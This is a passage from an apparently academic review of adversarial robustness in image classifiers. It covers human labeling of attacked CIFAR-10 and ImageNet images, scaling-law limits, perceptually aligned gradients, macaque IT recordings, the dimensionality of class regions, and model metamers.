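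The invalid images also limit the robust accuracy of any network that always agrees with people. If the human boundary crosses the ball for 727 of the 10,000 test images, such a network could score at most 92.7%. Counting only the deceptive images, where the crossing is clearest, would raise the limit to 97.2%. The true limit could be lower, because the attack provides only one image from each ball, chosen to fool the network, and the ball may contain others that people would label differently.

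A network that ignores human perception could exceed this limit. Yang and colleagues found that the ε-balls around images of different classes usually do not overlap, so a network could in principle keep the original label throughout every ball and score close to 100%. It would then make an invariance error wherever people see a different class. The human answers therefore show that perfect robust accuracy would require disagreeing with people, not that it is impossible.

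The same problem can arise during training. Bartoldson and colleagues altered the horse picture with the weaker ten-step PGD attack they use in training. The result looked like either a horse or a dog, but training would still label it "horse". They suggest removing invalid images from training as well as testing. They present this as a preliminary observation and do not estimate how many training images have this problem.

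### The plateau in the scaling laws

Bartoldson and colleagues arrived at a limit near 90% in a second way, without using human answers. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of generated data and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the network and its training set. For training images as good as real ones, the formula is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

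where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E remains. The shrinkage is slow. With the fitted value of 0.24 for α, it takes about 18 times as many weights to halve the first term.

To convert the loss into robust accuracy, they fitted a straight line to the results of their trained networks:

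accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

With unlimited weights and data, the loss would be E, estimated at 0.48. The predicted accuracy would then be 1.2575 − 0.3598, or about 90%.

The close match with the human estimate of 90.46% is suggestive, but it depends on the choice of formula. A more complex formula, fitted to all the study's datasets, gives E = 0.52, which the same conversion turns into an accuracy of about 87%. For images as good as those from one of the study's best generators, the simpler formula leaves a loss of 0.56, or an accuracy of about 84%. All these predictions extrapolate well beyond the networks used to fit the formulas. They are also for accuracy under a PGD attack, which is usually about one percentage point higher than under AutoAttack.

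Even if both limits are real, they may have different causes. The scaling law describes what one family of architectures can achieve with one training method, and the remaining loss could come from the architectures or the method. The human estimate includes mistakes that people also made on unaltered images. It also concerns attacks on one network, and attacks on a better network would produce different images. Invalid images could plausibly cause a plateau below 100%, but the match between the two figures doesn't establish this.

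Either way, current networks are a long way from the plateau. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance with their method would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Training the record network took a little over 10²¹, so this would require several hundred million times as much computation. They conclude that progress will require more efficient training methods, better architectures, and attacks that produce only valid images.

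### Noticing a change without changing one's answer

Researchers often describe perturbations of 8/255 as imperceptible. If people could not tell x′ from x, they would give both the same label, and the training objective's assumption would hold. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested whether people notice such changes.

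Each of 330 people recruited online saw 50 pictures of birds, 224 by 224 pixels in size. The pictures came from ten photographs, each shown unaltered and with attacks at budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants judged whether each picture had been altered. They detected more than 80% of the attacks at 8/255 and a majority of those at 4/255, but almost always missed the smallest ones.

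Four out of five pictures were altered, so a person who always answered "altered" would have been right 80% of the time. The low detection rate at 1/255 shows that participants did not do this. But the test was fairly easy in other respects, because participants had seen examples of altered and unaltered pictures beforehand and could compare five versions of each photograph. Someone who sees a single picture without warning would probably notice less.

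If people couldn't see the changes to an image, those changes couldn't alter the label they give it. The result removes that guarantee, but it doesn't show that any labels changed. A person can notice faint speckles all over a photograph of a sparrow and still call it a sparrow, and Redgrave and Czajka did not ask participants to identify what the images showed.

People can also miss an attack that changes how they label an image. A deceptive CIFAR-10 image may look like an ordinary small picture of a dog, and a viewer who has never seen the original horse has little reason to suspect an attack. Detection rates therefore cannot replace measurements of how people classify the images, and a smaller budget chosen to make attacks invisible might not be the one at which people's labels stop changing.

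Redgrave and Czajka also tried to protect the parts of a picture that matter for its class. During training, their method leaves the important pixels unchanged and applies the usual attack to the rest. For CIFAR-10, they used another robust network to identify the important pixels. A ResNet-18 trained this way had 82.3% clean accuracy and 35.1% under AutoAttack, compared with 74.4% and 28.4% for their own run of standard adversarial training. That baseline is weak, since Wang and Liu's run of PGD training on a ResNet-18 reached 82.9% and 46.7%. With a larger network, the method raised clean accuracy from 83.9% to 86.1% but lowered robust accuracy from 45.5% to 36.5%.

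Redgrave and Czajka also used outlines drawn by people for the bird photographs. Clean accuracy with a ResNet-50 rose from 34.6% to 52.3%, while robust accuracy at 8/255 was about 5% with either method. Keeping attacks away from the object might prevent some invalid training images, but they did not ask people to classify the altered pictures, so the gain could have another cause.

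## Small image changes that move human category judgments

An attack on a robust network can change what people see in a full-size photograph, while an equally large attack on a standard network hardly affects them. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) showed this with 119 people recruited online and pictures 224 pixels wide. Only three researchers judged the CIFAR-10 attacks at the benchmark budget, and those pictures were 32 pixels wide.

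### The experiment

Gaziv and colleagues took photographs from nine groups of ImageNet classes (dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect) and altered them with PGD in two ways. A disruption attack pushes the network's answer away from the correct category without specifying another. A targeted attack pushes the answer towards one chosen category, so each photograph has eight possible targets. The researchers generated the attacks using four ResNet-50 networks, one with standard training and three with adversarial training at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10.

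Each participant saw a picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of nine labelled buttons, with no time limit. Some trials showed only a blue circle or triangle. The experimenters used mistakes on these trials to measure how often a person pressed buttons at random, and corrected the results for this.

The attacks on the photographs went up to an ℓ2 distance of 50, but the main results are for 30. To compare this with the budgets in earlier experiments, divide by the square root of the number of pixel values, which is 150,528 (224 × 224 in three colours). The result is the root-mean-square change per value:

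30 / √150,528 = 0.077, or about 20/255

| ℓ2 distance | Root-mean-square change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2/255 | Training budget of the most effective robust network |
| 12 | 8/255 | Every pixel value shifted by 8/255 |
| 30 | 20/255 | Attacks in the main results |
| 130 | 85/255 | Typical distance between two ImageNet photographs |

A change of 30 is therefore visible. Redgrave and Czajka's participants already noticed most attacks at 8/255. Gaziv and colleagues call a change of 30 small because it is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs, and because people still recognise objects after random changes of that size. The change is also ten times the training budget of 3, so the attacked images lay far outside the balls that network was trained on.

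### How far people's answers moved

Disruption attacks made using the budget-3 network at a distance of 30 moved about 90% of people's answers out of the original category. Targeted attacks moved about 60% of answers to the prescribed category. People guessing at random would choose that category 11% of the time, and people who still recognised the original animal would almost never choose it.

Attacks guided by the standard network only weakly disrupted people's category judgments and did not shift them toward the target category. The experimenters also blended each photograph with a random picture of the target category, stopping at the same distance from the original, and this did not make people more likely to choose the target either. So people's answers depended on the direction of the change as well as its size.

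A larger training budget did not always help. The budget-10 network also produced reliable targeted attacks, but its disruption attacks changed fewer answers than the budget-3 network's at the same distance. The budget-1 network did worse than both. Gaziv and colleagues ranked the methods by how small a change began to attract people to the target, and the budget-1 network ranked below simple blending. Networks trained with ℓ∞ budgets, which include most of the robust networks in public rankings, had a significantly weaker effect than those trained with ℓ2 budgets.

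The results did not depend much on the starting picture. The target rate was 51% for photographs of the same animals from another source, 55% for arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media, and 70% for pure noise, although many of the noise pictures were unconvincing. Noise contains no competing object, and participants had no button for "none of these", so a faint resemblance to the target may have been enough. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect does not depend on a brief glimpse.

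Some images had answers from only two people, too few to establish a majority for each one. But if about 10% of answers stayed in the original category on average, then at least four-fifths of the starting photographs would have had most of their answers leave it. So in this nine-way task, the distance to the human boundary is usually less than 30.

That is only an upper limit on the distance. The images that changed people's answers were up to ten times as far away as an adversarial training budget of 3 allows, so this does not imply that training at that budget teaches wrong labels.

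### People needed about twice the change

An attack uses one network's gradients, which gives it an unfair advantage against that network. Gaziv and colleagues therefore compared people with a second network of the same kind, trained from different random starting weights. For the budget-3 networks, image changes typically had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's judgments as often as the second network's.

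Along these directions, the robust network's label changes before people's judgments do. The certified MNIST network's label, by contrast, stayed the same after people's judgments had changed. Adversarial training can therefore leave the decision boundary too close to an image in one setting and push it too far away in another.

The factor of two may overstate the difference in sensitivity between the second network and people. The second network shares its architecture, training data and training method with the guide, so an attack should transfer to it more easily than to a person. If someone could compute attacks directly against human vision, smaller image changes than those used here might shift people's judgments.

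### Standard networks' attacks have a weak effect

Attacks on networks without adversarial training have a weak effect on people too. Gaziv and colleagues cite *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) as part of the evidence for this. A team that included some of the same researchers later looked for the effect without a time limit. Their paper, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), used attacks on a group of networks trained only to classify images.

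In the most informative experiment, participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side. For example, one was altered to push the networks towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", although the photograph showed neither. Participants had to choose the version that looked more like a cat or, in other blocks, more like a truck. Both versions showed the same object, so the object could not determine the choice. A general preference for the cleaner picture could not explain the results either, because participants' choices between the same two images changed with the question.

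At an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, people chose the version that matched the attack 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and 85.3% for a neural network that was not used to make the attacks. The human effect was statistically reliable with 389 participants and grew as the budget rose to 16/255. But when people classified a single altered image, they made relatively few errors even at 16/255. The attacks made a photograph slightly more suggestive of another class, usually without moving it across the human category boundary.

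The small bias is consistent with the lack of a targeted effect in the nine-way task, because a person who sees a clear dog will press "dog" even if the picture has become very slightly more cat-like. The paired test can detect that slight shift, but it does not measure where people's answers change.

An earlier experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues shows why a control image is important. They flashed pictures altered by up to 32/255, followed by a masking pattern, and asked people to choose between the original class and the attack's class. People made more errors on these pictures than on controls in which the same perturbation was turned upside down before being added. The perturbation may have suggested the attack's class, or it may have happened to cover important parts of the object. In a version without a time limit, the cat-and-dog error rate was still 13.5% with the attack and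 8.9% with the control, so covering may explain some of the effect.

People preferred attacks made with networks based on self-attention, the mechanism used in vision transformers, to those made with convolutional networks. The self-attention attacks had more structure along the edges of objects. So even without adversarial training, attacks can have some of the features people respond to, though the effect is much weaker.

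### Why a robust network's gradients resemble objects

PGD follows the gradient, so the gradient determines what an attack adds to the picture. Displayed as an image, a standard network's gradient usually looks like noise, while a robust network's gradient tends to outline the object. Following the robust network's gradient far enough produces recognisable parts of the target class. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned.

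The effect does not require adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found it under randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its answers over many noisy copies of an image. This suggests that the cause is related to robustness in general rather than to PGD specifically.

According to *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022), the prevailing explanation for why robust networks have perceptually aligned gradients is that they learn features closer to those of human vision. This is plausible but mostly restates the observation, since it does not explain why resistance to small changes should lead to human-like features. Conversely, there is some evidence that training a network to have more perceptually aligned gradients can make it more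 robust.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer a geometric explanation. They assume that natural images, which occupy only a small part of image space, lie on a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Moving along the surface turns one natural image into another, for instance by changing the shape of an ear, while moving off it adds patterns that natural images don't contain.

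Suppose f is the network's score for one class and u is a small random change. The score then changes by approximately ∇f · u, so the average squared change is proportional to the squared length of the gradient ∇f. If u may only point off the surface, only the off-surface part of the gradient counts. The ratio of the two averages is therefore

(average squared change in score off the surface) / (average squared change overall) = ‖off-surface part of ∇f‖² / ‖∇f‖²

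If the gradient has length 3 along the surface and 1 off it, the ratio of its squared off-surface length to its squared total length is 1/10. For very small noise, it is a theorem that a network's output hardly changes under off-surface noise if and only if its gradient lies almost entirely along the surface.

Srinivas and colleagues separate the parts of an image that carry information about its class from the parts that don't, such as a background equally common behind cats and dogs. They prove that the best possible classifier has a gradient confined to the informative parts, and they hypothesise that people find gradients meaningful exactly when they are confined in this way.

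The attacker can change the image in any direction, but adversarial training would still produce such gradients, partly because the network must classify natural images as well as resist attacks. To classify them, it has to react to some differences along the surface where natural images lie. There are no natural images off the surface, so the network can lose its sensitivity there without becoming less accurate on them. This matches the margin measurements on CIFAR-10, where the nearby high-frequency boundaries disappeared.

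Srinivas and colleagues tested the idea on networks made robust in several ways and found that insensitivity off the surface correlated well with perceptual alignment. However, they measured alignment by comparing the networks' gradients with those of an image-generating model, not by asking people. They also distinguish weak robustness, a well-matched middle range, and excessive robustness, which affect alignment and accuracy differently. The nine-way experiment fits this pattern, since the network trained at budget 3 guided more effective attacks than those trained at 1 and 10. Nobody has tested whether the two optima have the same cause.

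A newer theory, from Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, explains why these gradients are also sparse, meaning that most of their values are close to zero. If an attacker can change each pixel value by at most a small amount ε (an ℓ∞ limit), the best attack shifts every value by ε in the harmful direction. This changes the score by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, so adversarial training tends to keep that sum small.

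Over four pixels, the gradients (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) both have an ℓ2 length of 1, but their absolute values sum to 1 and 2. An ℓ2 attacker therefore gains the same from both, while an ℓ∞ attacker gains twice as much from the second, so training against an ℓ∞ attacker favours the first, which is sparse.

Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for two-layer networks, in the limit where data and width grow without bound and the perturbation budget shrinks to zero. The objective they analyse is only loosely equivalent to ordinary adversarial training. In experiments, adversarially trained networks had smaller sums and sparser gradients than standard ones.

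A sparse gradient doesn't necessarily resemble anything, since a few scattered pixels are also sparse, though sparsity could make a gradient look cleaner. The human results are also evidence against sparsity as the main reason that attacks transfer to people. Gaziv and colleagues got their strongest effects from networks trained with ℓ2 budgets, for which the sparsity argument predicts no preference for sparse gradients, and weaker effects from ℓ∞ training. The geometric explanation fits these results better, but a stronger test would vary the two properties separately and ask people what they see.

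### Recordings from monkey cortex

If robust networks respond to image changes much as primate vision does, the similarity might also appear in the brain. Several teams have looked for it in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of macaques, the last stage of the brain pathway that recognises objects.

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, attacked 21 recording sites in IT. They could not compute gradients through a brain, so they fitted a robust network to the sites' responses, designed attacks on that model and showed the pictures to the monkey. They then refitted the model to the new responses and repeated the cycle over six days. For each site they computed

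sensitivity = average over images of [ largest change in response within the budget ] / usual variation in response across ordinary images

Dividing by the usual variation makes the IT sites comparable with the artificial units in a network's last layer before the class scores. The sites were about a tenth as sensitive as the units of a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than the units of two networks trained adversarially at an ℓ2 budget of 3. The monkey figures are lower limits on sensitivity because the attacks relied on an imperfect model. At a distance of 1, the measured effect grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth as the model improved.

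Each site responded more strongly to some ImageNet categories than to others, but small image changes could reverse this apparent preference. On average, an attack of about 4 was enough to make a picture from a non-preferred category produce as strong a response as one from a preferred category. At 10, the average response was 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the most-preferred categories. Yet the altered pictures usually didn't look like the preferred category.

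Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, gained finer control with a similar method. In three monkeys, they used a robust ResNet-50 to design pictures that would raise the activity of chosen IT sites without changing that of neighbouring sites. Activity at three individual target sites rose by 3.5 to 5.4 standard deviations of the ordinary response. Nearly the whole normal range spans about four standard deviations. For arbitrary combinations of sites, the intended shift averaged 2.7 standard deviations, about two and a half times the unintended one. The network predicted larger shifts than the monkeys' brains produced.

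These experiments used only robust networks as guides, so they don't show that adversarial training was necessary. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, made the comparison directly. They fitted a standard and a robust ResNet-50 to IT sites in two monkeys, and the two models predicted responses to natural photographs about equally well. Each model then generated pictures designed to drive a site to 11 different levels of activity. The correlations between intended and measured activity, averaged over five sites in each monkey, were:

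| Guide | First monkey | Second monkey |
|---|---|---|
| Robust network | 0.855 | 0.711 |
| Standard network | 0.470 | 0.308 |

Prince and colleagues also made pictures for which one model predicted a high response and the other a low one. Only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the recordings. The sample was small, at five sites per monkey, but the project has since grown. Binxu Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes recordings from five macaques with ten networks as guides. An adversarially trained ResNet and an adversarially trained vision transformer consistently steered neurons as intended. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* cites the team's full paper, by Prince and colleagues (2026), as reporting the same advantage for robust networks.

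Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain how a model can predict a neuron well and still fail to control it. Natural images vary a lot in some features and very little in others, such as high-frequency detail. Suppose the first kind of feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the second 0.01. The neuron responds only to the first, with a weight of 1. The fitted model gets that weight right but mistakenly gives the second a weight of 5. On natural images this mistake adds an error of only about 0.05, so the model's predictions correlate with the neuron's responses at more than 0.99.

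To drive the neuron, however, the experimenter changes the picture in the direction of the model's weights, (1, 5). About 98% of that step's length lies along the feature the neuron ignores. For a step of length 1, the model predicts that the response will rise by 5.1, but it rises by only 0.2. In the recordings, the models that failed at control tended to add high-frequency patterns. Srinivas and colleagues use the same geometry to explain gradients, though they reach it from pictures instead of brain recordings. This geometry also shows why accuracy on natural images is a poor test of whether two systems react alike to an attack.

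The cortical evidence favours robust networks over standard ones, but it reveals little about category boundaries. In the 2025 experiment, the altered pictures drove some sites beyond their natural range, yet Gaziv and colleagues found them nearly indistinguishable from the originals by eye. They suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to a similar percept. If so, a large shift in a few recording sites need not change what an animal sees. The monkeys in these experiments also only had to keep their eyes on a dot, so they did not report what category they saw.

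### Crossing two boundaries in the same direction

The nine-way experiment provides the direct evidence about categories. When an attack on a robust network also changes people's answers, it has moved the image across both the network's category boundary and the human one, whereas attacks on the standard network usually crossed only that network's boundary. Adversarial training therefore reorients the boundary near the image so that the shortest way across it is in a direction that affects how people categorize the image.

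Image changes designed to move a robust network's category judgments can also move people's, even if the two boundaries are in different places. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* makes this objection, arguing that a partial correspondence between two systems is enough for transfer. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo also allow that robust networks may miss some nearby changes that would alter people's answers, and may wrongly predict that others would.

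An example with two features, A and B, shows how this could happen. Both are 0 in the starting image. The network changes its answer when A exceeds 1, and people change theirs when A + B exceeds 2. An attack on the network raises only A, because the network ignores B. The network's answer changes at A = 1 and people's at A = 2, so the attack transfers and people need twice the change, as in the experiment. Yet the two boundaries meet at an angle of 45 degrees, and they assign many images to different sides:

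| Image | Network's answer | People's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A = 3, B = 0 | Changed | Changed |
| A = 0, B = 3 | Unchanged | Changed |
| A = 1.5, B = −1 | Changed | Unchanged |

An experimenter who follows the network's gradient finds only images like the one in the first row. To find the other two kinds, they must choose images another way, such as by looking for pictures on which two robust networks disagree.

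## How much of image space a robust network gives to each class

Attacks that start from a photograph explore the decision boundary only near that photograph. Most points in image space look nothing like a photograph, yet a network assigns a class to every point, often with high confidence. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured how widely the region that a network confidently assigns to each class spreads. In a standard CIFAR-10 network, this region spreads in almost every direction. In the most robust networks it spreads far less, but still much more than real photographs do.

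### Sampling the region of a class

Salvatore and colleagues call this region the network's perceptual manifold for a class c:

perceptual manifold of c = all images x with p(c | x) > 0.9

The network gives class c the probability p(c | x), where x can be any image with pixel values between 0 and 1. "Perceptual" refers only to the network's output. The region ends where confidence drops to 0.9, so it does not reach the decision boundary.

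To draw a sample, the experimenters start from noise, with every pixel value chosen at random between 0 and 1. They then follow the gradient to raise the probability of class c, much as in a PGD attack but without a perturbation budget. The search stops at the first image with confidence above 0.9. For the more robust networks, the search sometimes needed momentum or added noise to succeed, and it never succeeded for two combinations of network and class, one of which was the horse class in Bartoldson and colleagues' record network.

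### Counting the directions in which samples vary

Strictly speaking, every such region has 3,072 dimensions on CIFAR-10. A network's confidence changes continuously with the image, so an image with a confidence of 0.95 can move slightly in any direction without leaving the region. A useful measure has to account for how far the region extends in each direction.

The main measure in the study is the participation ratio. It uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the samples vary along them:

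participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If the samples vary in four directions with a variance of 3 in each, the ratio is 12²/36 = 4. If the variances are 9, 1, 1 and 1, the total is the same, but the ratio falls to 144/84, or about 1.7, because most of the variance is in one direction. Uniform noise the size of a CIFAR-10 image has a ratio of 3,072, while photographs of a single CIFAR-10 class have a ratio of about 10.

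A second measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the chance that the second neighbour is more than μ times as far away as the first is μ⁻ᵈ. The second neighbour is at least 10% farther away for about 39% of samples in 10 dimensions, but for fewer than one in 10,000 in 100 dimensions. The observed distances can therefore be used to estimate d. The estimate is too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially with d, so for the networks it is only a lower limit.

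### Narrower regions in more robust networks

The standard network in the study classifies 94.8% of unaltered test images correctly and has a robust accuracy of zero. The participation ratio of its regions is about 3,060. The neighbour measure gives at least 500, compared with about 20 for photographs.

Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The participation ratio, averaged over the classes, fell as robust accuracy rose, to about 250 for the most robust networks. The neighbour measure fell to about 150. Salvatore and colleagues describe the remaining gap to photographs as exponential, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. Doubling the width of a cube multiplies its volume by about 1,000 in 10 dimensions and by about 10⁷⁵ in 250 dimensions.

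They also looked at individual samples from four of the networks:

| Robust accuracy | Participation ratio | What the samples look like |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | About 3,060 on average | Noise in every class |
| 43.2% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | Nothing recognisable in any class |
| 60.0% | 289 (horse), 307 (dog) | Recognisable horses and dogs |
| 71.1% | 80 (deer), 133 (dog), 140 (horse) | Recognisable deer, dogs and horses |

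The network with 43% robust accuracy still has very wide class regions, so a network can resist many attacks and yet confidently label noise as a dog. Recognisable samples appeared only in the narrowest classes of the most robust networks. The experimenters judged by eye whether samples were recognisable and did not test this with participants.

Samples from standard networks had equal power at all frequencies, as white noise does, while samples from robust networks had relatively more power at low frequencies. This brings them closer to photographs and fits with robust networks relying on broad shapes. But the directions in which the samples varied most matched those of photographs only slightly better than random directions would.

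### Why a higher-dimensional region lies closer to every image

Salvatore and colleagues propose that adversarial examples exist because of these wide regions. If a network's "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, a photograph of a dog will almost always be near it. Similarly, a lamp in a room tends to be closer to a large flat sheet than to a long straight wire, because its distance to the sheet depends on only one direction, while its distance to the wire depends on two.

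They work this out for a simplified region, a solid ellipsoid with d dimensions at a random position in a D-dimensional image space. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

with R for the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. Each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6, which is the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The second term matters only if the ellipsoid is too small to reach the image within its own dimensions. With D = 3,072, the first term is 510 for an ellipsoid of 10 dimensions, 470 for one of 250, and 2 for one of 3,060. In their simulation, the total fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for ones with all 3,072 dimensions.

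Search distances in real networks follow the same trend. The average squared distance from the starting noise to the finished sample was close to zero for the widest regions and about 600 for the narrowest. For comparison, two random noise images are 512 apart. The search distances are upper limits on the shortest distances, because a search may not take the shortest route. Searches for the truck class that started from photographs covered slightly shorter distances, which correlated strongly with the distances from noise.

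However, the model does not reproduce the size of the effect. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives a squared distance of only 3, compared with the 50 that remains in the simulation even when the ellipsoid has every dimension. The model also implies that robust networks would gain little from regions as narrow as the spread of photographs. Going from 250 dimensions to 10 raises the first term from 470 to 510, which increases the distance by only about 4%. On this arithmetic, their remaining excess dimensions explain very little of why the best robust networks still fail.

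### ImageNet networks and CLIP

The same pattern appears in larger images. On ImageNet, with a confidence threshold of 0.8 and nine classes, a standard ResNet-50 had a participation ratio of more than 130,000 out of a possible 150,528. Photographs of one class had a ratio of about 20. As robust accuracy rose among robust ImageNet networks, the ratio again fell and the distance from random noise grew. Samples from the narrower regions began to show textures and parts of objects.

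Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model trained to match images with written descriptions. CLIP has no fixed classes, so they defined a region as the images whose CLIP similarity to a phrase is at least 0.6. For "a photo of a bedroom" and similar phrases, the participation ratio was above 135,000. It was just as high for a string of random letters, and the samples looked like noise in both cases. In a version with 32-by-32 images, the ratio was about 2,650 for both cats and trucks.

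CLIP had no adversarial training, so this result suggests only that wide regions don't depend on training with class labels. The threshold of 0.6 also excludes ordinary photographs of bedrooms, since real photographs typically reach a similarity of about 0.3 to such phrases, and white noise about 0.25. The search shows that CLIP can match something like noise to a phrase more strongly than it matches a typical photograph, but not how CLIP divides photographs from one another.

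### Objections to the argument

Several objections come from working through the method, not from published criticism. One is that the measured dimension depends on the starting points. If a tiny change makes the network confidently classify noise as a cat, the finished samples are almost the same as the starting noise, which has a participation ratio of 3,072. Their ratio will then be close to 3,072 whatever the shape of the region. It falls only when the search has to move the images a long way towards something they have in common. Dimension and distance are therefore not independent tests of the theory, because both depend on how far the search has to move the images.

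The estimated number of dimensions can depend heavily on how the images are sampled. Tausani and colleagues used an image generator to find pictures that a robust ResNet-50 scores highly as a chickadee, a small bird. The neighbour measure gave 10 to 30 dimensions for these pictures, about the same as for photographs. Each estimate used only 500 pictures, which lowers it, and the generator tends to produce natural-looking images. Still, the same measure gave at least 150 dimensions for robust CIFAR-10 networks when the samples came from noise.

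A wide region can also take up little space. A network can't give one image more than 90% confidence in two classes, so the ten class regions do not overlap and their volumes add up to at most the whole of image space. Salvatore and colleagues' claim that the standard network's region for a class fills nearly all of image space therefore can't be true of all ten classes. Blood vessels run close to nearly every cell in the body but make up a small part of its volume. The class regions may likewise be close to every image while filling little of the space, and that closeness is enough to make attacks easy.

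The comparison with people has a different weakness, because it uses natural photographs for people and searches from noise for the network. A standard network usually gives its test photographs at least 95% confidence, so most of them lie in its regions too. If the network were measured only on those photographs, its ratio would also be about 10. People also recognise cats in line drawings, silhouettes and badly distorted pictures, none of which are in the sample of photographs.

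Some distortions would hardly change the result. Suppose the pixel values in photographs of one class have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the participation ratio is 10. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every value raises the ratio only to about 13, because the noise adds very little variance in each direction. People tolerate roughly that much noise. In a pilot reported in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026), five people recognised half of the CIFAR-10 pictures with noise at an ℓ2 distance of 5, or a standard deviation of about 0.09. Drawings and silhouettes could raise the ratio more, since they differ from photographs in large, systematic ways. Nobody has measured how much, but the human figure is unlikely to be anywhere near 3,060.

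The fixed threshold of 0.9 is also stricter for robust networks, which typically give the test images they classify correctly a confidence of only 60% to 70%. A typical photograph of a class therefore falls outside the region a robust network gives that class. Dividing all of a network's scores by a constant, as Croce and Hein did, shrinks its regions without moving its decision boundary. With two classes, for example, a lead of 4 in score gives a confidence of 98%, but halving the scores lowers the confidence to 88%, which is below the threshold. A search that starts from noise must go farther to reach a confidence that is unusually high for the network, so the threshold probably makes robust regions look narrower than they are. A fairer comparison would set each network's threshold so that the same share of test photographs passes it.

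Finally, the trend across the 18 networks is a correlation. The networks differ in architecture, training data and method, and nobody had trained any of them to have narrow regions. Robustness could narrow the regions, because if a network resists small changes, noise must change a lot before the network confidently classifies it as a cat. Training networks to have narrow regions would help to settle this. A similar intervention helped for spatial frequency, where giving networks a preference that correlated with robustness did not make them robust.

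Earlier work suggests the opposite for a different kind of robustness. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) measured the dimension of class regions using flat slices of image space. Two flat spaces usually meet if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the space around them. In a room, for example, a line usually meets a plane but misses another line. They took a random flat slice through an image of another class and searched within it for an image that the network gave at least 50% confidence in the target class. They raised the slice's dimension until the search reliably succeeded. If that takes 40 dimensions in a 3,072-dimensional image space, the region has an effective dimension of about 3,072 − 40 = 3,032.

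In a standard CIFAR-10 network, every class had more than 3,000 dimensions by this measure, which agrees with the later result. But better networks tended to have higher-dimensional regions. The dimension rose with the size of the training set and the width of the network, and networks with higher-dimensional regions were more robust to random noise and image corruptions. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which cannot generalize to new images, had lower-dimensional regions.

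Both studies can be right, because Fort and colleagues measured resistance to random damage, not to attacks. Their results show that a narrow region is not in itself a sign of good classification. Agreement with people depends on which images the region leaves out.

### Images that a network treats as equivalent

A stricter way to look inside a region is to find metamers, which are stimuli that differ physically but produce the same response in a system. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks and asked people to name what the images showed.

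A network processes an image in stages. The experimenters recorded the activity that a photograph caused at one stage, then used gradient descent to change white noise until it caused nearly the same activity. The resulting image is called a metamer of the photograph. Two images that match at one stage also match at every later stage, so the network classifies them the same way. Participants saw each image briefly and chose one of 16 categories. If a network discarded only the information that people also discard, people could still recognise its metamers.

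For ten standard networks, people recognised the metamers less often as the matched stage got deeper, and were close to guessing at the deepest stages. Metamers from five adversarially trained networks were significantly more recognisable in every case. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect, so the benefit depends on the perturbations being adversarial. Making a standard network's metamers smoother helped somewhat, but less than adversarial training.

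Metamers from the deepest stages of the robust networks were still harder to recognise than photographs, even though people can identify badly distorted pictures when choosing among 16 categories. In similar tests on networks that recognise spoken words, adversarial training on sound waves made the metamers more recognisable in four of five cases and had no significant effect in the fifth.

More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 networks, some adversarially trained and some not, robustness and recognisability had a rank correlation of 0.73, but this came mostly from the difference between the two groups. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two versions of AlexNet that were equally robust because of their design, without adversarial training.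 One had much more recognisable metamers than the other.

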